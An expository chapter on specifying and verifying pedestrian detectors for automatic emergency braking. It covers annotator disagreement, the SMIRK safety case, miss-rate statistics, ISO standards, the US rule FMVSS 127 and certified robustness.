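For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets, and five people judged each flagged label that the study checked. On ImageNet, fewer than three of the five supported the original label in 2,916 cases. In 1,428 of these, about half, a majority agreed on a replacement. In 598, no answer had a majority, and in the rest either both labels applied or neither did. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, a majority agreed on a replacement for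 only 18 of 54 rejected labels, and 32 had no majority answer. Some of these disagreements may only reflect hurried work, because the study did not test whether the annotators would agree after a longer look.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators, who discussed difficult cases as they worked through the same 50,000 images. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, twice as many as Northcutt and colleagues had confirmed by checking only suspicious ones. But the annotators kept meeting questions that the instructions didn't answer, such as whether a face in a mirror is a face. They also began by labelling every visible object, but Volkov and colleagues dropped this rule because the labels for tiny objects depended on how hard each annotator looked. A requirement to detect every pedestrian has the same problem.

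Even medical specialists often disagree about what an image shows, so expertise alone does not remove disagreement. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a panel of radiologists graded 50 knee images for arthritis. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.18 for the exact grade and 0.38 for a yes-or-no version. *SAGE* (2026) reports 0.51 to 0.62 on a similar scale for several questions that three experts answered about 100 endoscopy images. Annotators probably disagree less about street images, because there is usually a fact about whether somebody was standing in the road, whereas arthritis develops gradually and the boundaries between grades are partly a convention.

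### What disputed labels do to a miss rate

Suppose a requirement allows a detector to miss 0.1 per cent of pedestrians. In a test set of 10,000 labelled pedestrians, the detector may miss 10. If annotators dispute 2 per cent of the labels, 200 cases have no agreed answer, which is 20 times the number of misses allowed.

Suppose the detector misses 5 of the 9,800 undisputed pedestrians and fails to report 80 of the 200 disputed ones. If those 80 are all pedestrians and the 120 it reported are not, its miss rate is 85 out of 9,880, or 0.86 per cent. If the 120 are pedestrians and the 80 are not, its miss rate is 5 out of 9,920, or 0.05 per cent. The data can't establish whether the detector fails badly or passes comfortably.

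The test still gives a definite result for some detectors. A detector with more than 10 undisputed misses fails, whatever the disputed cases really show. A detector is certain to pass if its undisputed misses and the disputed cases it doesn't report total 9 or fewer. But such a detector must report at least 191 of the 200 disputed cases, so a car using it might brake for many posters and shadows. For any other detector, the labels can't confirm a miss rate much lower than the share of cases that are both disputed and unreported.

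Two per cent is not a pessimistic assumption, given that Penquitt and colleagues found 131 in-between objects alongside 896 labelled pedestrians. People whom the annotators overlooked cause a further problem because they are not among the 10,000. Penquitt and colleagues estimated in 2025 that even their new pedestrian labels might miss about 0.5 per cent. In a test set of this size, that is about 50 people, five times the number of misses allowed. If the detector misses the same small, dark figures as the annotators did, the test will not count them. These labelling problems add to the ordinary sampling error from testing on a limited number of images.

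### Keeping the disagreement, removing it or looking elsewhere

One remedy is to keep the whole distribution of answers instead of a single label. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image. They chose these images partly because the low resolution makes people disagree. Classifiers trained on the distributions were more accurate than those trained on single labels, by 1 percentage point on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 2 points on the images least like the training data.

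Distributions also allow a single miss rate, because an object with a 0.6 probability of being a pedestrian can count as 0.6 of a pedestrian. If the 200 disputed cases above have a probability of 0.5 each, the 80 unreported ones add 40 expected misses to the 5 undisputed ones. The expected number of pedestrians is 9,900, so the miss rate is about 0.45 per cent and the detector fails.

A probability calculated from annotators' answers describes their judgments. If half of them see a person in a dark shape, it doesn't follow that half of such shapes are people, since the annotators may share a bias. Penquitt and colleagues checked their probabilities against three experts and found that boxes the experts rated "maybe" averaged 0.48. This suggests that the crowd agrees with experts, but the experts were judging from the same images. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026)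 argues similarly that 94 per cent accuracy against unstable diagnostic labels does not mean that a system matches clinical reality 94 per cent of the time. The wording of the question can also change the probability. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) found that suggesting a class to annotators raised its probability by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in one dataset, but had no such effect on KITTI.

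Excluding the disputed cases makes the arithmetic easier. The detector in the example then misses 5 of 9,800 undisputed pedestrians and passes. Northcutt and colleagues similarly left images without a single agreed label out of their corrected scores. In the knee study, excluding the 23 hardest of the 50 images raised yes-or-no agreement from 0.38 to 0.52, but *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* warns against treating the higher figure as the panel's overall reliability. On the road, the disputed cases probably include many small or partly hidden people, and Zhang and colleagues found that detectors have particular trouble with such people. A car can't exclude disputed cases while driving, because nothing marks them as disputed. A developer who excludes them from the test has verified only that the detector rarely misses pedestrians whom annotators easily agree on.

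A more cautious rule would require a detection whenever at least 2 of 11 annotators see a pedestrian. This rule is just as exact and keeps most of the difficult cases in the test, but it leads to more false alarms. Choosing 2 instead of 1 or 3 is a decision about acceptable risk, and it can't be derived from the meaning of "pedestrian".

Evidence from outside an ambiguous image can sometimes settle what it shows. ImageNet contains a photograph of a snake that could be either of two species that non-experts can barely tell apart. Volkov and colleagues identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, where only one of the two species lives. The video that Zhang and colleagues showed their annotators also helped, since a few more seconds of footage can reveal that a dark shape is walking. Data from another sensor may help too, but it often leaves the object's class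 uncertain, as Uber's lidar did with Herzberg.

Developers can also stage scenes with a person or a dummy at a measured position, so that they know what is there before recording. This removes disputes about what was there, but the problem of the hidden person remains. If the dummy stands in deep shadow and no annotator can find it in the image, the ground truth still includes a pedestrian, and someone has to decide whether the detector should have found it. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) similarly observes that an experiment with a known signal location mainly tests the limits of human perception. Staging is also slow, because checking a miss rate of 0.1 per cent takes thousands of scenes. The result applies to public roads only to the extent that the staged scenes resemble them.

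## An emergency-braking detector specified by error rates and data

Staging scenes is much cheaper in a simulator, which also records exactly where it placed each person. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used a simulator to develop SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. They published its complete safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case specifies the detector by maximum error rates and a description of the images on which to measure them, without defining "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

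SMIRK exists only in the commercial simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC, and Borg and colleagues warn against using it in a real vehicle. They chose an easy operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system has to work. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. People sitting or lying on the road are out of scope. Even so, the safety case contains 34 items of evidence and argument, following AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning.

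### From hazard to threshold

The project partners identified two hazards in an initial workshop. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, who may well die, although the driver still has a chance to brake. The second, which they call ghost braking, is that SMIRK brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. The top-level safety requirement, that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, covers both hazards.

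A collision is "imminent" if it is less than 4 seconds away, calculated by dividing the distance to the object by the speed at which the gap is closing, both measured by radar. When a collision is imminent, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. It compresses that part and tries to reconstruct it, which works badly for unfamiliar things, so a large reconstruction error counts as a reason not to brake. If the detection also passes some simple plausibility checks, such as whether the pedestrian is on the ground, the car brakes as hard as it can.

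The learned component must therefore identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" once the time to collision falls below 4 seconds, and reject input that does not resemble the training data. Most of the numerical targets use a range of 80 metres, which is consistent with the 78 metres a car covers in 4 seconds at 70 km/h. The numerical targets allow a certain percentage of errors instead of requiring identification in all valid scenarios.

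Borg and colleagues adapted several targets from an earlier York study of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020). Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues required the detector in that study to identify pedestrians from 50 metres away, miss each one in at most 1 in 5 frames, and place them within 50 centimetres of their true position. They chose 50 metres as the distance a car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h if it slows by 20 km/h each second. Steady braking at that rate takes 3 seconds and 25 metres, so the figure is either a mistake or includes about 1.5 seconds of delay before braking.

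The limit of 1 in 5 frames is reasonable if the next component ignores changes that last a single frame, as Gauerhof and colleagues assume. But their camera takes 30 images per second, so five frames last a sixth of a second. SMIRK processes 10 images per second, so five frames last half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres.

The link between hazard and threshold is weakest for the detection rate. Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent figure from a worked example in AMLAS and then confirmed that SMIRK could reach it. This shows that the target is achievable, but not that a detector barely meeting it is safe. They allow far more misses than false alarms, which makes sense if drivers can compensate only for misses, but the hazard analysis doesn't produce either limit.

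### The measured results

Engineers who had not helped develop the detector tested it on 208,884 simulated images, using figures the developers had kept out of the training data. These are the results for four of the targets.

| Target | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
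| False alarms per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates the detector's performance because Borg and colleagues divided by all the images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored 96.3 per cent. The position errors were also well within the limit of 50 centimetres, with a median of 1 centimetre and a maximum of 12.8. SMIRK had to process at least 10 images per second, which allows a tenth of a second for each, and the slowest image took about a twentieth of a second.

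SMIRK does not meet all its requirements as written, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it does. The written rule allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of five-frame sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3 per cent. On these images, SMIRK exceeds the written limit for sequences when it uses the anomaly detector and the limit for false alarms when it doesn't. The version with the anomaly detector did pass on the developers' own test images.

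Some detections were wrongly counted as false alarms. The tests used the usual threshold of 0.5 for intersection over union. In one image, the detector found the pedestrian and braking would have been right, but the detection scored only 0.3, probably because a single visible pixel below the person's arm had greatly enlarged the true box. The simulator's labels avoid disagreement between annotators, but somebody still has to choose a rule for scoring detections against them.

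The partners also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple geometric shape, then repeated them with small random changes. They chose the 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations of position, speed, angle and appearance so that every pair of values occurred at least once. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios it braked as soon as the time to collision fell below 4 seconds, and it avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The detector met its requirement, but the car did not have enough room to stop and barely slowed before the impact.

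### The dataset as part of the specification

A miss rate is defined only for a chosen set of images. A limit of 7 per cent is much easier to meet if most of the images show a person standing alone in sunlight than if most show crowds at dusk. Salay and Czarnecki objected to using a training set as a specification. Gauerhof and colleagues instead wrote requirements for the training and test data, grouped under four criteria, and Borg and colleagues adapted these requirements for SMIRK.

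| Criterion | Example from the York study | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Crossings are of a type found on UK roads | Images show a road environment that matches the operational design domain |
| Complete | A "sufficient range" of distances from the crossing | All distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| Accurate | No box is more than 10% larger in any dimension than necessary | The same |
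| Balanced | Comparable numbers of examples for each relevant class and feature | Enough examples of each gender and age group for fairness |

These requirements can show that a dataset is unsuitable. Gauerhof and colleagues applied theirs to JAAD, a public collection of street video from North America and Eastern Europe. It had no British pelican crossings, no fog, nobody running and nobody with an umbrella. Most pedestrians were also much closer than 50 metres. A detector trained on JAAD had an average miss rate of 8 per cent for fully visible people between 100 and 200 pixels tall, but 47 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. A single average over all sizes would have hidden most of this difference.

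Checking whether a dataset contains a pelican crossing is much easier than deciding when a range is "sufficient". Borg and colleagues replaced "sufficient" with "all" or "complete" to make the requirements more specific. This works for distance, which is a number. For people, they defined the complete range as the eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue, which were six adults in various casual and business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. The project partners, who reviewed this choice in a formal inspection, and the journal's referees, who reviewed the safety case, judged the data complete.

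The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses on the verification images, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. His working clothes were probably too unfamiliar, since the training data contained only three figures, a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres, where each of the three verification figures appears in about 29,000 images. The miss rate at that range averaged 3.2 per cent for all three figures but was about 9 per cent for the worker, above the 7 per cent limit. SMIRK did brake for him immediately in all four of the main system tests in which he appeared. But the requirement to reject unfamiliar input conflicts with the requirement to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance.

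The data is even less complete for things that aren't pedestrians. The developers added only spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders to the simulated world, so the absence of ghost braking in the tests is weak evidence of how the system would respond to dogs, bins or posters. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that how to specify negative examples in simulated data is an open question. The data requirements also call for different levels of occlusion, but the simulated world had no parked vehicles to hide pedestrians, and the tests counted a pedestrian as occluded if the edge of the image cut them off.

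A checklist makes completeness less subjective, because anyone can repeat the check and get the same answer. Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, compared eight public pedestrian datasets with a list of driving conditions. Three included rain, but none included falling snow, fog or smoke, and the three with night-time images did not record whether the headlights were on low or high beam. However, a checklist can reveal only missing conditions that somebody thought to list. This one has entries for pedestrians and cyclists, but not for a person pushing a bicycle, as Herzberg was.

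In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, a survey from York, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) say that terms such as "sufficiency" are subjective without a reference for comparison. They found only one framework that supplies one. It collects a domain's concepts, using methods such as automated text analysis, and checks how many of them the dataset covers. This is more systematic than asking the developers, but it can miss important concepts that are absent from the texts.

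### How much evidence a small miss rate needs

Suppose a detector misses each pedestrian with probability $p$, and the encounters are independent. The chance of no misses in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

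About 43 encounters without a miss are enough to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a detector misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians. If its true miss rate were higher, it would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect record over those encounters. Showing that it misses at most one in a million takes about 3 million encounters without a miss, or about 4.7 million if there is one miss.

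Such numbers are harder to reach with video than the 36,000 images an hour from SMIRK's camera suggest, because successive frames show the same person in the same light and almost the same position. A detector that misses one frame will therefore often miss the next, as SMIRK did. Without the anomaly detector, it missed about 0.14 per cent of the images of pedestrians within 80 metres. If the misses had been independent, about 0.002 per cent of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more. The measured share was 0.13 per cent, roughly 70 times as high. When Borg and colleagues divided their development data, they kept frames from the same sequence together so that near-copies of the training images would not appear in the validation set.

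The bound therefore depends heavily on what counts as a trial. The verification data has 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they come from 1,848 scripted runs, 616 for each of three figures. If SMIRK had missed nothing, the bound would have been 0.0015 per cent counting every image and 0.16 per cent counting every run. There are only three trials, one for each figure, of how well SMIRK detects people who look different from those in its training data. The exact formula then gives a bound of 63 per cent, which is almost uninformative. Even the bound based on runs would be doubtful, because the developers chose the runs from a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances rather than at random.

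The bound also holds only for the distribution the test encounters were drawn from. Suppose a detector misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians by day and 1 in 100 at night. If 1 per cent of the test encounters are at night, its overall miss rate is about 0.02 per cent. A fleet with 30 per cent of its encounters at night will have a miss rate of about 0.3 per cent, 15 times as high, with the same detector. If developers know about the difference, they can measure the two rates separately and weight them. They can't do this for a condition that nobody recorded, and the sample provides no bound for a condition that never occurred in it.

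### What practitioners could not specify

Engineers in industry have trouble with the same steps. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, recruiting them through the Swedish car industry and their own contacts. The sample is small and not random, but it includes people who write requirements, label data, train networks and test vehicles.

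One practitioner described starting from a top-level requirement not to collide with an object more than once in a billion hours. By the $3/n$ rule, testing this directly would take 3 billion hours without a collision. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need about eight years, and the software could not change during that time. The practitioners therefore divide the requirement among components. One approach is to use several algorithms and sensors in parallel, so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian.

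If two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. About 3,000 encounters without a miss are enough to support each detector's rate. But heavy rain or an unusual posture can affect both detectors at once, so their misses may not be independent, and testing the combined rate directly takes about 3 million encounters. Redundancy helps a great deal if engineers have good physical reasons to expect the detectors to fail in different situations, as with radar and a camera, but the combined rate is then based on an assumption of independence instead of a direct measurement.

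Breaking requirements down into requirements on data and labels was even harder. Interviewees could often work out roughly what accuracy a function needed, but not how precise the labels had to be to achieve it. One said that image quality has objective measures, such as sharpness, but that their effect on a network's performance is not at all linear. Clients sometimes set precise accuracy targets that were impossible to meet with the data they supplied.

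Coverage was a problem for the same reason as in SMIRK. One interviewee wondered whether to divide the possible scenes with child pedestrians by the size of the box, its contents or the surroundings. Without such a division, nobody can say whether a dataset contains enough children, or enough variety among them. Another asked whether recognizing 99 per cent of the boxes is good enough, and whether finding everyone is acceptable if half of the detections are false. Some interviewees had given up on writing complete requirements at the start. They wrote rough ones and refined them as tests revealed how the vehicle should behave. This is practical, but it means the tests help determine the requirements they are supposed to check.

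The York survey suggests that these difficulties extend beyond this case. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe "pedestrian" as inherently unspecifiable and consider partial specifications, supplemented by monitoring on the road, the most viable approach. They report that AMLAS, which Hawkins helped develop, identifies what developers need to demonstrate but gives little detail on how to write good safety requirements for a learned component or judge them.

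They also warn that recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, doesn't translate directly into safety. Recall counts every miss equally, but missing a speed limit sign matters less on an empty road than on a busy one, and missing a pedestrian who is walking away from the road matters less than missing one who is stepping in front of the car. SMIRK partly avoids this problem by restricting its main targets to objects that the radar has identified as on a collision course.

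### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard that Salay and Czarnecki tried to adapt, deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A detector that runs exactly as its developers built it but misses a pedestrian has not malfunctioned in this sense. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Borg and colleagues, who worked from a draft, describe the process. Developers specify the function, analyse its risks and look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour. They then test the system in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function and repeat the process.

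Estimating the risk from unknown scenarios is the hardest part, because the $3/n$ rule and the problem of unrepresentative samples both apply. Hsu argues that the conventional methods in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 don't fully address how to verify and validate machine learning.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, fills part of this gap for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, before there is enough agreement for a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the derivation of safety requirements for the learned component, the quality and completeness of its data, verification and validation, and the evidence for an assurance argument. SMIRK's developers followed broadly the same steps. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues give a longer account of the same interviews in *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception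 Systems*, where they report that practitioners find it difficult and expensive to comply with safety and AI standards that keep changing.

Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians. Borg and colleagues note that under standards such as ISO 21448, each company decides how to collect its evidence and argue that it is sufficient. A company can therefore follow the whole process and still choose its own threshold and definition of "complete", unless a law prescribes the test.

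## The United States rule on pedestrian emergency braking

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks and prescribes the test for it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the standard in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The current text defines "pedestrian test mannequin" but not "pedestrian" (*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). To pass the pedestrian tests, a car must warn the driver and brake without hitting the mannequin.

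US law requires NHTSA to state its standards in objective terms, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A manufacturer and NHTSA therefore need to get the same result if they test the same car separately. A requirement to detect every pedestrian wouldn't ensure this. Even a maximum miss rate would give different results with different images or annotators. A test with a mannequin needs no annotators, and it is easy to see whether the car hits the mannequin.

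### The mannequin and the track

The standard refers to a separate regulation for the design of its two mannequins, an adult and a child. According to a database kept by NIST, the US standards institute, NHTSA adopted ISO 19206-2:2018, the international standard for pedestrian targets, as part of the rule. It covers the targets' size, clothing, movement and appearance to radar. Standard No. 127 specifies that a moving mannequin faces the way it is going and swings its legs, while a stationary one faces away from the car with its legs still.

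| Scenario | Car's speed (km/h) | Mannequin's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the right, a quarter of the way across the car's front | 10 to 60 | 5 | Day |
| Adult crosses from the right, to the middle of the car's front | 10 to 60 | 5 | Day and dark |
| Adult crosses from the left, to the middle | 10 to 60 | 8 | Day |
| Child crosses from the right, from behind two parked cars, to the middle | 10 to 50 | 5 | Day |
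| Adult stands in the car's path | 10 to 55 | 0 | Day and dark |
| Adult walks ahead of the car in the same direction | 10 to 65 | 5 | Day and dark |

The positions in the first four rows are where the car would hit the mannequin if it didn't brake. Scenarios run both by day and in the dark have the same speed range in both conditions. In the dark, testers run the low-beam and high-beam tests separately. The car drives in a straight line and holds its speed from 4 seconds before the expected collision. At 60 km/h with a crossing mannequin, the car is then 67 metres from the collision point.

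Standard No. 127 supplies substitutes for all three things missing from the formula by Girard-Satabin and colleagues. The inputs are physical situations instead of images, the mannequin replaces the predicate "contains a pedestrian", and the degree of strictness is no contact at all. Unlike SMIRK's targets, the standard does not allow a share of failures. The tester may choose any speed in the range, so the requirement covers infinitely many possible tests. In this respect it resembles a formal specification, although NHTSA can check it only by running some of the tests.

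The requirement applies to the whole car, as Seshia and colleagues recommended, so it doesn't matter whether the software classifies the mannequin as a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It also doesn't have to specify when a detector should report a partly hidden person. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a response to requests for changes, corrected an error in the scenario with the hidden child. Engineers can work out from the current version how quickly the car has to react.

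The parked cars must be at least 2.2 metres from the middle of the test car's path. At that minimum, the child comes into view about 2.3 metres from the middle and reaches it about 1.7 seconds later. A car travelling at 50 km/h is 23 metres away when the child appears, and it needs about 11 metres to stop if it brakes at 9 m/s². This leaves 12 metres, or a little under 0.9 seconds, for the software to recognize the danger and the brakes to take effect. Unlike SMIRK's detection target, this time limit follows from the layout of the test.

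### The general duty

The standard also has a general requirement, separate from the track tests, that the car brake automatically when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. This requirement covers real pedestrians of any size and in any clothing. But it is weaker than the test requirement because the car doesn't have to avoid the collision. The standard defines emergency braking as braking to "avoid or mitigate" a collision, so a car that slowed down but still hit the person could comply.

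It is also much harder to enforce, because it leaves "pedestrian" undefined, as well as "imminent", which SMIRK's developers had at least set at 4 seconds. If a car failed to brake for somebody on an electric scooter, NHTSA and the manufacturer could disagree about whether the duty applied.

The general duty also holds only under the standard's test conditions. These exclude rain, fog, wet roads and temperatures below freezing. The light must be either at least 2,000 lux (daylight) or at most 0.2 lux (nearly complete darkness). Dusk and most streets with working lamps fall between the two. There must also be no vehicles or stationary objects within 7.4 metres of either side of the car's path, except those that belong to the test. On a literal reading, the duty would not apply on an ordinary street with parked cars. NHTSA probably doesn't intend this, but a manufacturer could use the wording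 to defend a car that failed to brake.

| Situation | General duty | Track tests |
|---|---|---|
| Child of a different size from the mannequin | Applies | None |
| Person in a wheelchair | Depends on the meaning of "pedestrian" | None |
| Group of people | Applies | None |
| Pedestrian at a junction where the car is turning | Applies | None |
| Pedestrian under street lamps | Doesn't apply if read literally | None |
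| Pedestrian in rain or fog | Doesn't apply | None |

A separate provision partly addresses bad weather by requiring the system to detect when something blocks its sensors and to turn on a warning light if it can no longer meet the requirements. This should help when mud or snow covers a camera, but not necessarily when the sensors are clear and rain makes a person harder to recognize.

Herzberg's death shows how much a real crash can differ from the tests. She crossed from the left at night, but the standard's tests include crossings from the left only in daylight. The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h), just inside the range of the general duty but 12 km/h faster than any test with a crossing mannequin. She was also pushing a bicycle, and no test uses a mannequin with a bicycle.

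### From the track to the road

A pass on the track is good evidence of how a car will perform on the road only if people look enough like the mannequin to the car's sensors. Clothing can make a difference, as it probably did for SMIRK's construction worker, but none of the tests in Standard No. 127 vary what the mannequin wears. A pass therefore doesn't show how the car would respond to someone in a reflective jacket, who looks quite different in headlights. A manufacturer could also train its detector on pictures of the mannequin, and the car might then pass even if it was much worse at recognizing people.

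Even if detection is perfect, stopping distance also depends on the road surface. The tests take place on dry pavement with very good grip. Braking at 9 m/s², a car stops from 60 km/h in about 15 metres. On a wet road where it can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 28 metres.

Some evidence suggests that darkness is a problem both on the test track and on the road. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that in preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA ran these tests for its New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars for buyers, but the announcement gives no failure rates. Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose ‘Automatic Braking’ Rule* (2023) reported that existing systems prevented virtually no crashes with pedestrians and other vulnerable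 road users after dark on roads without streetlights.

These findings agree, and they support testing in the dark, but they don't show that a car that passes the dark tests will prevent crashes on dark roads. Showing that would require comparing pedestrian crashes between cars that pass and cars that fail, adjusting for differences in where, when and how people drive them. NHTSA's estimate of the standard's benefits doesn't show it either, because the estimate is a forecast and includes collisions between vehicles. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* gives that estimate as at least 360 lives saved and more than 24,000 injuries prevented each year.

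### Limits on false braking

A car that braked hard for anything upright near its path could pass every pedestrian test. The standard therefore includes two tests for false braking, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over the kind of steel plate that road workers use to cover trenches. In the other, it drives between two cars parked 4.5 metres apart. The car fails either test if it decelerates at least 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) more than it would from the driver's braking alone.

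These are reasonable tests, since a radar might mistake a large piece of metal for an obstacle. But there are only two, and neither includes anything that looks like a person, such as a poster or a reflection. Bridges and signs over the track aren't allowed either. In Land Line's *NHTSA*, truck drivers complain of false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on curves. Standard No. 127 doesn't apply to heavy trucks, but the complaints describe causes of false braking that the two tests don't cover.

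One collision with the mannequin fails the car, while needless braking on the road counts against it only if it also happens in one of the standard's two tests for needless braking. A manufacturer that is unsure of passing therefore has a reason to make the car brake on weaker evidence. Outside the standard, buyers who dislike sudden stops give it a reason to do the opposite.

### Objections and the proposed delay

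Manufacturers have made a similar argument. The trade group Alliance for Automotive Innovation and several car companies asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard in June 2024. NHTSA made limited changes that November, and the Alliance sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month at the government's request. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report from November 2026, describes the case as still pending.

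The Alliance claims that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology and would make cars brake unpredictably. The imbalance between the tests makes the concern about braking plausible. However, the requirement that the Alliance calls unrealistic in the Reuters report is to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h. The pedestrian tests use much lower speeds, so that objection has little to do with them.

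On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The proposal would also clarify how closely a car must keep to the test speed and add procedures for checking that the car can detect its own malfunctions. The original dates were still in force in December 2026, because the public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is officially published, although NHTSA's headline describes the deadline as already extended. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and on the risks of unexpected stops.

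NHTSA says it delayed the deadline because the technology has progressed less than it expected. In the notice, which Land Line quotes, the agency worries that manufacturers may be unable to certify some vehicles, which they then could not legally sell. Safety groups disagree. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, noting that 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking and arguing that the industry had more than five years to prepare. The 90 per cent figure is weak evidence, because having a braking system is much easier than avoiding the mannequin in the dark at every speed up to 60 km/h. But the preliminary tests aren't a strong argument for delay either. They show that current cars have difficulty three years before a deadline that was meant to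 make manufacturers improve them.

Other critics wanted the standard to cover more people. Streetsblog USA reported that the League of American Bicyclists welcomed NHTSA's initial 2023 proposal but objected that it had no test with a cyclist, although a similar European rule did. The final version has no such test either. Adding one would be fairly simple, requiring only another test target and another set of paths and speeds, but each new target makes testing more expensive and represents only one kind of road user.

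## Certified tolerance to noise, rotation and weather

NHTSA can run only some of the infinitely many tests that Standard No. 127 allows. A proof could cover every case in a stated range. Researchers who verify image networks usually start from a labelled photograph and require the network to give the same answer for every slightly altered version of it. This gives them something to prove without having to define "pedestrian".

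### Local robustness

The altered versions make up the perturbation set. The simplest perturbation set contains every image within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. With $x_0$ for the photograph and $f(x)$ for the class that the network assigns to an image $x$, the network is locally robust at $x_0$ if

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x) = f(x_0) \quad \text{for every image } x.$$

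The distance on the left is the largest change to any single brightness value. With 256 brightness levels, $\varepsilon = 1/255$ lets every value move up or down by one level, independently of the others. Most such changes look like faint noise, if they are visible at all.

This property supplies both missing parts of the formula by Girard-Satabin and colleagues. The set of inputs is everything within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$, and the required output is the label an annotator gave $x_0$. The only assumption is that the same label is right for every image in the set. The property also consists of simple inequalities, one pair for each brightness value, which suit the solvers already developed for networks like ACAS Xu. These advantages made it the standard property for verifying image networks.

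Girard-Satabin and colleagues stress that certified tolerance is a local property, tied to one photograph. A global version would require any two images within $\varepsilon$ of each other to get the same class. They consider this intractable to verify. If "any two images" includes all pixel grids, the global version is also too strong, like the rule that no shift may change the answer. A series of small steps can turn any image into any other, so all images would have to get the same class.

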